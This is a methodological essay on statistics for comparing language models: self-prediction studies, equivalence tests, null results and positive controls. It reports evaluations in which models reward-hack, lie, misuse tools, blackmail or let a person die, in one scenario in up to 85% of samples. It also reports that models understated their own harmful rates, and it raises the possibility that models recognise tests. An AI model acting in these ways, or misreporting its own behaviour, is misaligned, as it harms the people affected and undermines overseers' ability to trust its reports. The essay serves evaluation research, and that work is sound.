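| Both models at the same two settings | Temperature, reasoning mode or system prompt | The difference holds at both settings |
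| Interleaved collection | Server load, outages and changes over time | The models differed as served during that period |
| Blind grading | The grader's reaction to model names | The grader rates the replies themselves differently |

None of these controls is enough for a claim about the weights. For that, researchers need to run both models themselves, with the same software, precision, system prompt, temperature and reasoning mode. They also need an exact measure of the behaviour, or a grader whose errors they have checked on both models. With closed models, they can only make claims about the models as served. The census therefore supports the claim that Claude Fable 5, as served through OpenRouter between July and early October 2026, preferred less common one-word answers than Claude Sonnet 5. It doesn't show that their weights would produce the same difference under identical settings.

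## Testing whether a prediction is specific to one model

Researchers who know that models differ may want to predict how one of them will behave in untested situations. They could ask the model, or an analyst who has read its past results, how often the model would give in to a user who insists on a wrong answer. Such a forecast can score well without using any information specific to that model. If most AI assistants give in more often on moral philosophy than on arithmetic, a forecaster who knows only this will beat chance for most of them.

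Beating chance is therefore too weak a test. In Blandfort and Pawar's study of self-prediction, the average measured behaviour of other models correlated with the target's behaviour at 0.53. A forecast that correlated at 0.4 would be much better than chance, but worse than assuming that the target behaves like the average of the other models.

### What to compare a forecast with

| Comparison | What it helps to establish |
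|---|---|
| The target's noise ceiling | How well any forecast could score |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | How much of the target's behaviour is common to all of them |
| The same question about AI assistants in general | Whether naming the target adds anything |
| The same forecast scored against other models | Whether the forecast fits the target better than models it doesn't describe |

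The last comparison can reverse the ranking of two forecasts. Suppose each model's rates across subjects are the sum of a pattern that all models share and a pattern of its own, and that the two patterns are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A forecast that captures only the shared pattern correlates at 0.71 with the target and with every other model. A very noisy forecast of the target's own pattern might correlate at 0.27 with the target and at zero with the others. The second forecast scores much lower, but it is the only one that contains information specific to the target.

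Scoring a model's forecast against its own behaviour and that of one other model isn't enough to show that the forecast is specific to that model, because some models are easier to predict than others, and some forecasters are better. If every model predicts that it will never misbehave, the safest model's forecast will fit its own behaviour better than any other model's. To avoid mistaking this for a model-specific prediction, researchers can score every model's forecast against every model's behaviour, then compare the average score for matching pairs with the average for mismatched pairs. If all the forecasts are identical, these averages are equal.

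### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced the version of this design that later studies use, in *Looking Inward*. They asked models about hypothetical prompts, such as what the second character of a model's response would be if it had to complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". If the model's usual completion is "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". Other questions were about whether a number would be odd or even, or whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking option. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

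Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to that type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the examples were the only source of information, the two should have predicted the first model about equally well. On six datasets that weren't used in training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. On average, the models were about 15 percentage points more accurate on themselves than on each other, so the gap can't be explained by one model being better at predicting or easier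 to predict.

GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more examples didn't close the gap. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any new questions about itself. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

These predictions do contain information about the particular model, but it may come from a simple process. Binder and colleagues suggest "self-simulation", in which the model internally works out its answer to the embedded prompt and then computes the property. A more sceptical explanation is that fine-tuning merely taught the models to ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and answer the question with one extra step. In both cases, researchers could get the same information by running the embedded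 prompt itself.

The advantage disappeared on tasks where this shortcut is less useful. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer at predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write or the length of a response. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would change its answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?", while GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting the same thing about Llama. Even on the main tasks, GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points.

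### Controlling for similarity

A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so it might predict its own behaviour better than other models can, even without special access to its own workings. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, criticise Binder and colleagues for not controlling for this. Their own study included 21 open models, some of them nearly identical, such as versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random seed used to start training.

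One study measured each model's preference between two sentences in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the log-probabilities the model gave the sentences. The stated measure came from asking questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and recording how strongly the model favoured each answer. The study then correlated model A's stated preferences with model B's direct preferences for every pair of models, including each model paired with itself. If a model can introspect, its stated preferences should correlate with its own direct preferences more strongly than similarity between models predicts.

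A model's stated preferences matched its own probabilities no better than they matched the probabilities of versions trained from different random starts. Among the 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, the correlation between stated preferences and preferences measured from probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. The answers carried some information, since similar models matched each other better than dissimilar ones. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result, including for random word sequences where no answer was correct.

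In the regression that adjusted for similarity, models were slightly worse at predicting themselves than expected. That estimate is less convincing than the comparison with near-identical versions, because each model's similarity to itself is exactly 1 and the expected value depends on extending a straight line from less similar pairs. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger or closed models might give a positive result. They also didn't fine-tune any model to predict itself, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that such training can work.

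*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reconciles the two studies by distinguishing self-modelling from introspection. On that reading, models predict themselves better than other models because they can use their own learned concepts, but this doesn't show that they are aware of how they process information. For someone who only wants a forecast, this distinction matters less than the choice of wrong targets. A forecast that fits the target better than it fits a model from another company may fit another model in the target's family equally well, which would make it specific to the family rather than to the target.

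### Forecasting behaviour across situations

The experiments so far concern single prompts. Blandfort and Pawar asked whether models know how their behaviour varies across situations. Their nine evaluations covered:

- demographic bias, factual knowledge and sycophancy
- reward hacking, here choosing an answer that earns more points although the model believes it is wrong
- lying and misusing tools under pressure
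- an airline service agent's policy violations and, separately, its transfers of customers to human staff
- scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, leak information or let a person die

The twelve model entries were six small and mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which were each entered twice, once with reasoning off and once at low effort. The researchers compared fifteen prediction methods. For eight of the evaluations, they chose each method's settings on one part of the data and wrote down their claims before scoring the rest, the frozen test split, once. They used the blackmail and leaking scenarios only for testing.

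| Source of the forecast | Mean correlation with the target's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The target, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The target, asked the same about a generic AI agent | 0.16 |
| The target, shown its own results on other conditions | 0.19 |
| An outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4), shown the same results | 0.28 |
| The target, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The target, shown the items but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
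| Other models' average answers about themselves, given the items | 0.35 |
| Other models' average measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information improved the forecasts, but asking about the model itself did not. With the exact items, forecasts from the self-question scored 0.03 lower than those from the generic question, with a 95% interval from 0.10 lower to 0.03 higher. These intervals come from resampling combinations of model and evaluation as if they were independent, but many combinations share a model or an evaluation, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

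The 0.35 for other models' answers may overstate how well each of those models predicts, because averaging many forecasts removes some of their noise. Scoring single forecasts against every target avoids this problem. On the combinations that allowed this test, the models' item-informed answers correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

This comparison also helps to interpret the generic question. A model that reads a test item may use its own response as a guess about AI agents in general. Its generic answer would then contain information about the model itself, so even if that answer scored as well as the self-answer, this wouldn't show that the self-answer is generic. In a small experiment with named models, Blandfort and Pawar found signs of this. When model A saw factual questions and predicted model B's score, its predictions correlated at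 0.28 with A's own results and only 0.21 with B's. But across all the evaluations, the advantage for the right target was only 0.02, so the forecasts contained little such information.

Checking the results on a frozen test split prevented a false discovery. In the data used to choose settings, the advantage for the right target seemed to come mainly from tool misuse and factual knowledge, at 0.21 and 0.17. On the test split, these figures fell to −0.11 and 0.03. Three of the thirteen outcomes specified in advance failed to replicate as stated, including this one.

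Blandfort and Pawar also tested whether the forecasts help predict the target's behaviour beyond what the average behaviour of other models predicts. The direct self-reports did not, but the item-informed forecasts had a small partial correlation of 0.12 with the target's behaviour after accounting for that average (interval 0.05 to 0.20). This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the forecasts could also reflect features of the items that affect AI assistants generally but that this particular average misses. A more direct test correlates the difference between a model's answers to the self-question and the generic question with the difference between its behaviour and the average. Across four versions of the questions, these correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.05, and every interval included zero.

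### How much there is to know about one model

A failure to find self-knowledge is less informative if all the models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated the *knowable self-specific share*, the part of a model's reliable variation that other models don't share:

1 − (r_pool/c)²

Here r_pool is the correlation between the target's measured rates and the average of the other models, and c is the target's noise ceiling. Dividing r_pool by c corrects for noise in the target's rates, and squaring the result gives the share of reliable variance that the other models account for. If r_pool is 0.6 and c is 0.8, the self-specific share is 1 − 0.75², or 0.44. Without the correction, the share would be 0.64, because measurement noise would count as something the model could know about itself.

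The share ranged from about 0.04 for factual knowledge, where models do worse on the same subjects, to about 0.97 for the airline agent's policy violations. It was about 0.10 for reward hacking and 0.76 for demographic bias. Perfect self-knowledge would therefore add almost nothing on factual knowledge but a great deal on demographic bias. But on demographic bias, the self-question and the generic question both scored 0.26 when the models saw the exact items.

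The results on the two airline evaluations are less clear. The item-informed self-question scored 0.11 on policy violations and 0.22 on transfers, while the generic question scored −0.09 and 0.02. Each of these evaluations had only seven test conditions, so if there is no relationship, a correlation for one model has a standard error of about 0.4. The gaps could easily be due to chance, and so could part of the 0.97. The models also saw only the start of each conversation, so they had to predict not only their own tendencies but also how a long exchange would develop.

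Blandfort and Pawar use the share to rank evaluations, not as an exact measurement. The share depends on which models are in the pool, and adding a close relative of the target would usually lower it. It is also an upper bound on what self-reports could achieve, because a model may have stable habits it cannot report.

### Errors in order and errors in level

Correlation measures whether a forecast puts the conditions in the right order and spaces them correctly. It ignores a constant error, which excess bits detect. Suppose a model gives in to pressure at the following rates on three subjects, and two forecasters predict those rates in advance.

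| | True rate | First forecast | Second forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject 1 | 20% | 5% | 40% |
| Subject 2 | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Subject 3 | 60% | 45% | 40% |
| Correlation | | 1 | Undefined |
| Excess bits, with many samples | | 0.115 | 0.083 |

The first forecast has a perfect correlation although it is always 15 points too low. The second has the right average and the lower excess, but it contains no information about which subjects are riskier, so Blandfort and Pawar would give it a correlation of zero.

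A forecast can have few excess bits and still fail to rank conditions, because averages in bits give little weight to rare behaviour. If the true rates are 1%, 2% and 3%, a forecast of 2% for every subject averages less than 0.003 excess bits, but it would not help a safety team find the riskiest subject. A study should therefore report both excess bits and a ranking score.

The study found that models given only a description underestimated their own rates by 19 percentage points on average, and by 42 points for misusing tools under pressure. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the models predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves than for a generic agent, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact items. For factual knowledge, where a high rate is flattering, naming the model raised the predictions instead. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the test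 results, so they call it descriptive.

Blandfort and Pawar recommend the generic question as equally accurate and less biased. This holds for correlation and average bias, but the typical error was about the same size for both questions. Predictions made from a description had a mean absolute error of 25 points for the self-question and 27 for the generic one. With the exact items, the errors were 23 and 24 points. The generic question's average bias is smaller partly because its overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

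Many self-reports were exactly 0%, so researchers who use excess bits would have to set a minimum probability. They should fix it in advance, as with the smoothing constant. If the true rate is 20%, raising a forecast of 0% to 1% gives an excess of 0.62 bits, while raising it to 0.1% gives 1.27 bits.

Excess bits also works for comparing a prediction with the wrong model, because it subtracts each target's own variation. The test still needs every pairing of prediction and model, because a forecast of very low rates will fit cautious models better, regardless of who made it.

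### Training and narrower tasks

Blandfort and Pawar note that their results cover only nine public evaluations and low-effort reasoning, and leave out the tests on which a model never misbehaved. They also can't tell whether models recognised the tests and behaved differently, or fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting. The frontier models' self-reports scored only 0.02 higher than the smaller models', but the interval runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so a real improvement is still possible.

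The strongest evidence against a general negative conclusion comes from models trained to describe themselves. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), fine-tuned models explained their own internal workings more accurately than other models could, even more capable ones. This held for all three kinds of explanation tested, including explanations of how changes to a model's internal activations or parts of its input would affect its output.

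An experiment described in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) gives even clearer evidence of model-specific information. Researchers fine-tuned models to choose between options according to random weights on each option's attributes. The weights the models reported correlated with the true weights at 0.54 and 0.50, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for untuned models. General knowledge of AI assistants can't explain this, because the weights were random. The models may have stored a fact about their preferences during training instead of observing their own decisions, but the reports would be specific to them either way.

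Some evidence doesn't depend on training a model to predict itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations from other model families, including those from stronger models. The comparison used different families, so Song and colleagues' objection still applies, and a closely related model's explanations might have been just as useful.

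However, training doesn't always give a model an advantage in predicting its own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own.

Blandfort and Pawar's fine-tuning experiments suggest that success may depend on the type of question. When they repeated Binder and colleagues' training, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on single prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the mean correlation for its self-reports about behaviour across situations barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. Three other models also made large or moderate gains on single prompts, with little change in the broader self-reports.

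Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on their own rates of agreement with groups of statements. The models became much better at predicting a measure of their tendency to say yes, but the training also changed that tendency. They warn that a trained model may partly describe how it behaved before training. This fits Qwen2.5 72B, whose predictions correlated at 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour. But Llama's behaviour changed most, and its predictions correlated at 0.74 with the old behaviour and 0.93 with the new. Llama's result is closer to Binder and colleagues' finding that self-predictions can follow a change in behaviour.

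Fine-tuning can also make a model easier to predict in general. After this training, Llama's self-reports on demographic bias improved by 0.22, but the correlation between its behaviour and the average of other models also rose by 0.13. Only the remaining 0.09 could be a gain in self-knowledge. Researchers who train a model to predict itself therefore need to measure its behaviour again and recalculate every comparison, including the one with the other models' average.

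Blandfort and Pawar suggest a possible reason for the split between single prompts and broader tendencies. A model computes its response to a single prompt while it reads that prompt, so training may only need to teach it to report something already in its activations. Its rate of misbehaviour across many situations may not be present in any one computation, and training could then teach it only the rates for particular groups of items. They propose testing this by using a probe, a simple classifier, to look for the model's own rates in its activations as it answers.

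## What a null result supports

Most of the results on self-prediction are negative. When researchers report "no significant difference" between two models, the models may behave similarly, the study may have been too small to detect a difference, or it may have used a measure that doesn't capture the difference.

Suppose three teams compare how often an old and a new release comply with harmful requests, using a separate random set of requests for each release.

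| Study | Old release | New release | 95% interval for the change, in points | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 replies per release | 20% | 22% | −9 to 13 | The study couldn't tell |
| 400 replies per release | 20% | 22% | −4 to 8 | The releases are fairly close |
| 400 replies per release, with a grader that marks every reply as a refusal | 0% | 0% | −1 to 1 | Nothing about the releases |

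None of these changes is statistically significant. With 100 replies, the data are compatible with a rise of 13 points, which would be serious. With 400 replies, a rise of more than 8 points is unlikely.

A team can get a similar warning before the study starts by calculating the minimum detectable effect. For a rise from 20%, it is about 18 percentage points with 100 replies per release and 8 points with 400. If the team cares about a 10-point rise, a null result from 100 replies per release would be weak evidence against it.

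But the minimum detectable effect isn't an upper bound on the true difference. Once the data are in, researchers should use the confidence interval to judge how large the difference could be. Hoenig and Heisey's *The Abuse of Power* (2001) gives an example in which the estimated effect is 2, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 4.01, so the result isn't significant. A true effect of 4 is compatible with the data because it lies inside the interval, even though the test had a 97% chance of detecting an effect that large.

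### Power computed from the result

Some statistics programs report *observed power*, the power a study would have if the true effect were exactly the one it estimated. Hoenig and Heisey show that the p-value alone determines observed power, so researchers are wrong to argue that a null result with high observed power is good evidence of no difference. In a standard two-sided test, a p-value of 0.05 always gives about 50%, and a p-value of 0.24 always gives about 22%.

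The argument from observed power can even rank studies in the wrong order. Suppose two studies both find a gap of 6 points, with standard errors of 3.5 and 6 points. Their p-values are 0.09 and 0.32, and their observed power is 40% and 17%. By this argument, the first study would be better evidence of no difference because its observed power is higher, although its data fit that hypothesis less well.

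Hoenig and Heisey found articles in 19 journals that recommended power calculations for interpreting null results. Colegrave and Ruxton (2003) recommend confidence intervals instead, though they describe the belief in using power calculations this way as common among biologists.

Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) points out that this criticism doesn't apply to every power analysis done after data collection. If the effect size comes from somewhere other than the results, such as a 10-point rise that would stop a release, the calculation correctly describes what the design could detect, but it doesn't show which differences the data rule out.

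### Positive controls

An interval can't reveal that a grader marks every reply as a refusal. Researchers can check for such faults with a *positive control*, which means running the complete procedure on two models known to differ and seeing whether it reports a difference. If it doesn't, a null result from the same procedure is uninformative.

The control can be a pair of models that earlier work found to differ. In the One-Word Census, for example, Parikh found that Sol and Luna, two versions of GPT-5.6 released on the same day, scored 1.94 and 1.60 bits (p < 0.001). This pair would be a demanding control for a new study that uses the same score to compare closely related models.

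Researchers can also create a difference of known size. If the old release complies with 20% of requests, replacing a random eighth of its replies with compliant ones raises the expected rate to 30%. This tests the grader and the statistics, but not the prompts, because the researchers inserted the compliant replies themselves. To test whether the prompts can bring out the behaviour, they need a model fine-tuned or instructed to comply more often.

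The control difference should be about as large as the smallest difference that matters. For example, the two-state cases that van Rooyen simulated were all easy, so the high detection rate doesn't show that the adapted test would find a subtle difference. The control also needs more than one successful run, since even ten detections in ten runs only show with 95% confidence that the procedure detects this difference at least 74% of the time.

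### Testing for equivalence

To support a claim that two models are close, researchers need a test whose null hypothesis is that the models differ by enough to matter. *Making 'null effects' informative* notes that no statistical procedure can confirm from a sample that a difference is exactly zero. A test can, however, reject differences large enough to matter.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the standard method, known as two one-sided tests. For the two releases, it works as follows:

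1. Before seeing the data, fix the equivalence margin, for example 10 points in either direction.
2. Test the hypothesis that compliance has risen by 10 points or more, with a one-sided threshold of 5%.
3. Test the hypothesis that it has fallen by 10 points or more, with the same threshold.
4. Conclude that the releases are equivalent only if both tests reject.

The two one-sided tests give the same result as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the equivalence margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test cuts off 5% at one end. The tests need no correction for multiple testing, since both have to reject to show equivalence.

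With 400 replies per release, the observed change of 2 points is 2.8 standard errors below a 10-point rise and 4.2 above a 10-point fall. Both tests have p-values below 0.01, and the 90% interval runs from −3 to 7 points, so the releases are equivalent at this margin. With 100 replies per release, the interval runs from −7 to 11 points and the test against a 10-point rise has a p-value of 0.08, so the team can't conclude either that the releases differ or that they are equivalent at this margin.

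A difference can also be statistically significant but negligible. With 10,000 replies per release, a change of 2 points would have a 95% interval from about 1 to 3 points, which excludes zero but lies well inside the margin. The argument from power fails here too, because it allows a claim of equivalence only when the result is non-significant. As Hoenig and Heisey point out, a more precise study therefore has to find a smaller difference to support the same claim.

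Equivalence tests need somewhat larger samples than ordinary tests, according to Lakens. If both releases really comply 20% of the time, a margin of 10 points requires about 275 replies from each for 80% power, and a margin of 5 points about 1,100. Small real differences increase the required sample size further. If the new release really complies 25% of the time, showing equivalence at the 10-point margin takes about 860 replies from each.

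### Choosing the margin

A margin should be based on what a difference would mean in practice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of lower back pain studies, where researchers use a difference of 9 mm on a 100 mm scale because patients start to say they feel "slightly better" rather than "equal" at that point. A developer could similarly find out how large a change in tone or refusals users notice.

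A margin in bits is hard to judge until researchers translate it into rates. For a small gap δ near a rate p, the divergence is roughly

δ² / (2p(1 − p) ln 2)

An excess of 0.03 bits corresponds to a shift of about ten percentage points when a behaviour's rate is near 70%. For a rare behaviour, the same excess allows the rate to more than triple, from 1% to about 3.6%. Averaging can hide large changes too. An average excess of 0.03 bits across forty items could come entirely from one item with an excess of 1.2 bits, such as one where the old release answered yes 44% of the time and the new one always does. Researchers should therefore set separate margins, in percentage points, for any rare or harmful behaviour they care about.

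Since a true divergence can't be negative, an equivalence test on excess bits needs only the upper limit of the interval. It also needs enough samples per item, because a downward bias that can only hide a difference in an ordinary test can lead to a false claim of equivalence here. With five samples, the 80/20 predictor described earlier had an expected excess of −0.018 bits and a true divergence of 0.041. With many such items, the interval would narrow around −0.018, and researchers using a margin of 0.03 would declare the models equivalent even though the true divergence exceeds that margin.

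When no theory or practical consideration suggests a margin, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect the study has enough power to detect. He argues that a very wide margin will at least show readers how little a small study can rule out. This is a poor rule for harmful behaviour, because a developer with 100 replies per release would get a margin of about 18 points, which would allow a 20% compliance rate to nearly double.

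Hoenig and Heisey argue that in public health and regulation, wrongly concluding there is no difference is often the worse error. The null hypothesis should then be that a harmful difference exists, so that whoever claims safety has to provide the evidence. Lakens notes that regulations often set the equivalence margins in drug development.

The same reasoning applies when a new model might comply more often with harmful requests. The developer benefits from a wide margin while other people bear most of the risk, so someone outside the release decision should set the margin before data collection. They can base it on expected use. For example, if a model receives a million harmful requests a month, each additional percentage point of compliance means 10,000 more harmful replies. Only a rise in compliance matters here, so it is enough to test whether the rise is smaller than the margin.

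### Behaviour that never occurred

Suppose a model never attempts blackmail in 50 runs. If its true rate is r, the chance of seeing no attempts is (1 − r)⁵⁰. This chance falls to 5% when r is 5.8%, so the upper 95% bound on the rate is about 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick approximation of the bound. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 runs without an attempt, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

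Comparing two models is even harder. Suppose each has 50 runs, and one attempts blackmail three times and the other never does. Randomly reassigning the runs to the two models would put all three attempts with the same model 24% of the time, so the p-value is 0.24. Five attempts against none give a p-value of 0.056, and six give 0.027, so it takes six to pass the 5% threshold. If one model never attempts blackmail and the other does so in 6% of runs, a study of this size has only an 8% chance of detecting the difference. For 80% power, the second model's rate has to be about 15%.

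The bound also depends on how researchers group the runs. Blandfort and Pawar used 24 versions of their blackmail, leaking and life-or-death scenarios, and sampled each model 20 times on each version. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 nano never took the harmful action. With 480 samples per model, the upper bound on a model's average rate across all 24 versions is about 0.6%. For any one version chosen in advance, the bound is 14% because it rests on only 20 samples.

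Other models serve as a positive control. In one version of the scenario in which a person may die, a model took the harmful action in up to 85% of samples, so the scenario can elicit the behaviour and the grader can detect it. But this control can't show whether the three models recognised that they were being tested and would behave differently elsewhere.

### When one comparison is significant and another isn't

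A study that finds a significant difference between models A and C, but not between B and C, has not thereby shown that A differs from B. Gelman and Stern (2006) warn against this inference in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*.

The blog post *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* describes two separate experiments that estimate effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the estimate of 25 is significant (p = 0.012). But the difference between the estimates is 15, with a standard error of 14, so chance could easily produce it.

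If we compare both A and B with the same samples from C, the noise in those samples cancels when we subtract one difference from the other. If we measure all three models equally precisely, the standard error of the gap between A and B is then 10 rather than 14, but the gap still isn't significant (p = 0.13).

Two results can have very different p-values without differing significantly from each other. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p-values of 0.2 and 0.005, which correspond to estimates 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If they come from two identical experiments, the difference between the estimates has a p-value of 0.28. Researchers who want to know whether two results differ have to test the difference directly.

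### Bayes factors

A *Bayes factor* is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Unlike a p-value, it can support the null hypothesis, and a value near 1 means the data hardly distinguish the two hypotheses. But researchers have to state which effects are plausible under the alternative hypothesis, and the Bayes factor can depend heavily on that choice.

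For the model that didn't attempt blackmail in 50 runs, we can compare the hypothesis that it never does with the hypothesis that it sometimes does. If it never does, the probability of seeing no attempts is 1. If it sometimes does, the probability depends on the rates the researchers consider possible.

| Rates treated as equally plausible under "sometimes" | Probability of zero events in 50 runs | Bayes factor in favour of "never" |
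|---|---|---|
| 0–100% | 0.02 | 51 |
| 0–6% | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| 0–1% | 0.79 | 1.3 |

Researchers who considered both hypotheses equally likely beforehand would give "never" a probability of 98% in the top row, but only 56% in the bottom row. The bottom row applies to harmful behaviours that are likely to be rare if they exist, so 50 runs provide almost no evidence about them. A study that reports a Bayes factor should therefore fix the alternative in advance and show how the result changes under other reasonable choices. Lakens suggests reporting Bayesian results alongside standard tests, because the two answer different questions.

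### The census and self-prediction results

Parikh's affinity test, which tested for similarity rather than difference, flagged none of the 5,460 pairs of models in the census, but it had so little power that the result is inconclusive. The abstract's statement that "no single pair of models is distinguishable at this sampling depth" is easy to misread as meaning that no two models could be told apart. Other tests in the paper do distinguish pairs such as Sol and Luna.

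The census data would also allow a positive control. Most of the 47 routes that ignored the temperature setting in the greedy re-run should have produced a second batch of ordinary answers from the same model. If the affinity test didn't flag a model paired with its own second batch, we couldn't expect it to flag any other pair.

Before scoring the test data, Blandfort and Pawar set a margin of 0.05 for differences in correlation, one fifth of the correlation that item-informed self-predictions had reached on the development data. They also decided in advance which claim each possible interval would support, and used 95% intervals, which are stricter than the usual 90%.

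In the preregistered comparison, the self-question scored between 0.10 lower and 0.04 higher than the generic question. The upper end is below 0.05, so the result supports the claim that asking about the model itself has no meaningful advantage. It doesn't support the claim that the two questions are equivalent, because the self-question could be noticeably worse.

The comparison between frontier and smaller models is inconclusive. Its interval extends about 0.15 on either side of the estimate, which is too wide to fit within a margin of 0.05 whatever the estimate. Blandfort and Pawar correctly call it a null result rather than evidence of equivalence. Equivalence tests on correlations need care in small studies, because *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* cites simulations in which the standard procedure missed its intended error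 rate when samples and margins were small.

Some of the self-prediction nulls may reflect how the researchers asked. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models directly how often they would misuse tools under pressure, all of them answered practically 0% for every situation, so the answers couldn't correlate with behaviour. The researchers then asked in slang and added a reassurance that models do this all the time. Llama 4 Maverick began to give varied answers, which correlated with its behaviour at about 0.47. This model could therefore provide information that the direct question didn't elicit, although the slang wording didn't help with the others.

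They also tried a *list experiment*, in which a model reports only how many behaviours on a list it would show, so it never has to disclose a particular one. The average correlation was 0.00, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.10. They call this a "powered null". The result rules out anything but a weak correlation, although the interval is wider than the margin they used for their main comparisons.

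### Reporting an inconclusive comparison

A report of an inconclusive result should include the counts, the interval, the margin and who set it, the minimum detectable effect and the result of a positive control. Suppose the two releases have 50 replies each, and an outside reviewer has set a margin of 2 points. The report could read:

> The new release complied with 3 of 50 harmful requests and the old release with 0 of 50, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% interval −2 to 16, p = 0.24). This result is inconclusive because it neither shows that the new release complies more often nor rules out a rise larger than the 2-point margin that an outside reviewer set before data collection. If the old release never complies, the study had 80% power to detect a difference only if the new release complies with about 15% of requests or more. In nine of ten control runs, the same procedure detected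 a version of the old release altered to comply with 20% of requests. If both releases really comply with 3% of requests, a study would need about 900 replies from each to rule out a 2-point rise with 80% power.
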